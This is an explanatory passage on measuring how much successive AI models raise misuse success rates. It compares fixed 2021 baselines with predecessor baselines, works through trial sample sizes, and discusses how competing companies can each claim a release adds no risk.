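| 2021 tools | 10% | – | 1.0 |
| Model 1 | 14% | – | 1.4 |
| Model 2 | 19% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Model 3 | 25% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Model 4 | 32% | 1.3 | 3.2 |

If the threshold is a doubled success rate, Model 3 crosses it when compared with the tools of 2021, but no model crosses it when compared with its predecessor. Comparing each model only with the previous one hides the total increase. A fixed baseline year prevents a company from treating each increase in risk as part of the baseline.

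The comparison with 2021 also needs fewer people because the difference is larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting Model 3's effect at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 100 people per group if the comparison group had only 2021 tools, and about 740 per group if it had Model 2. A small trial could therefore miss a real increase from one model to the next, and the company might conclude that the new model adds no risk.

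But the moving reference shows what a company would achieve by withholding a model. If Model 2 is already public, withholding Model 3 would keep the success rate at 19% rather than return it to the 10% of 2021. Attributing the full increase since 2021 to Model 3 would therefore overstate the benefit of withholding it.

This argument becomes less reliable when several companies decide at the same time. Suppose two companies each have a model that would raise the success rate from 19% to 25%. If each expects the other to release its model, both can claim that their own release adds no risk because the rate will reach 25% anyway, even though it would have stayed at 19% if both had waited. Anthropic responds to this kind of problem in its policy by recommending rules for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

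Researchers can measure both effects in one trial by giving one group 2021 tools, another the best model already available, and a third the new model. A trial that compares Models 2 and 3 needs about 1,480 people, and adding 100 who have only 2021 tools would increase that by about 7%. This works only if the researchers can still recreate 2021 conditions.
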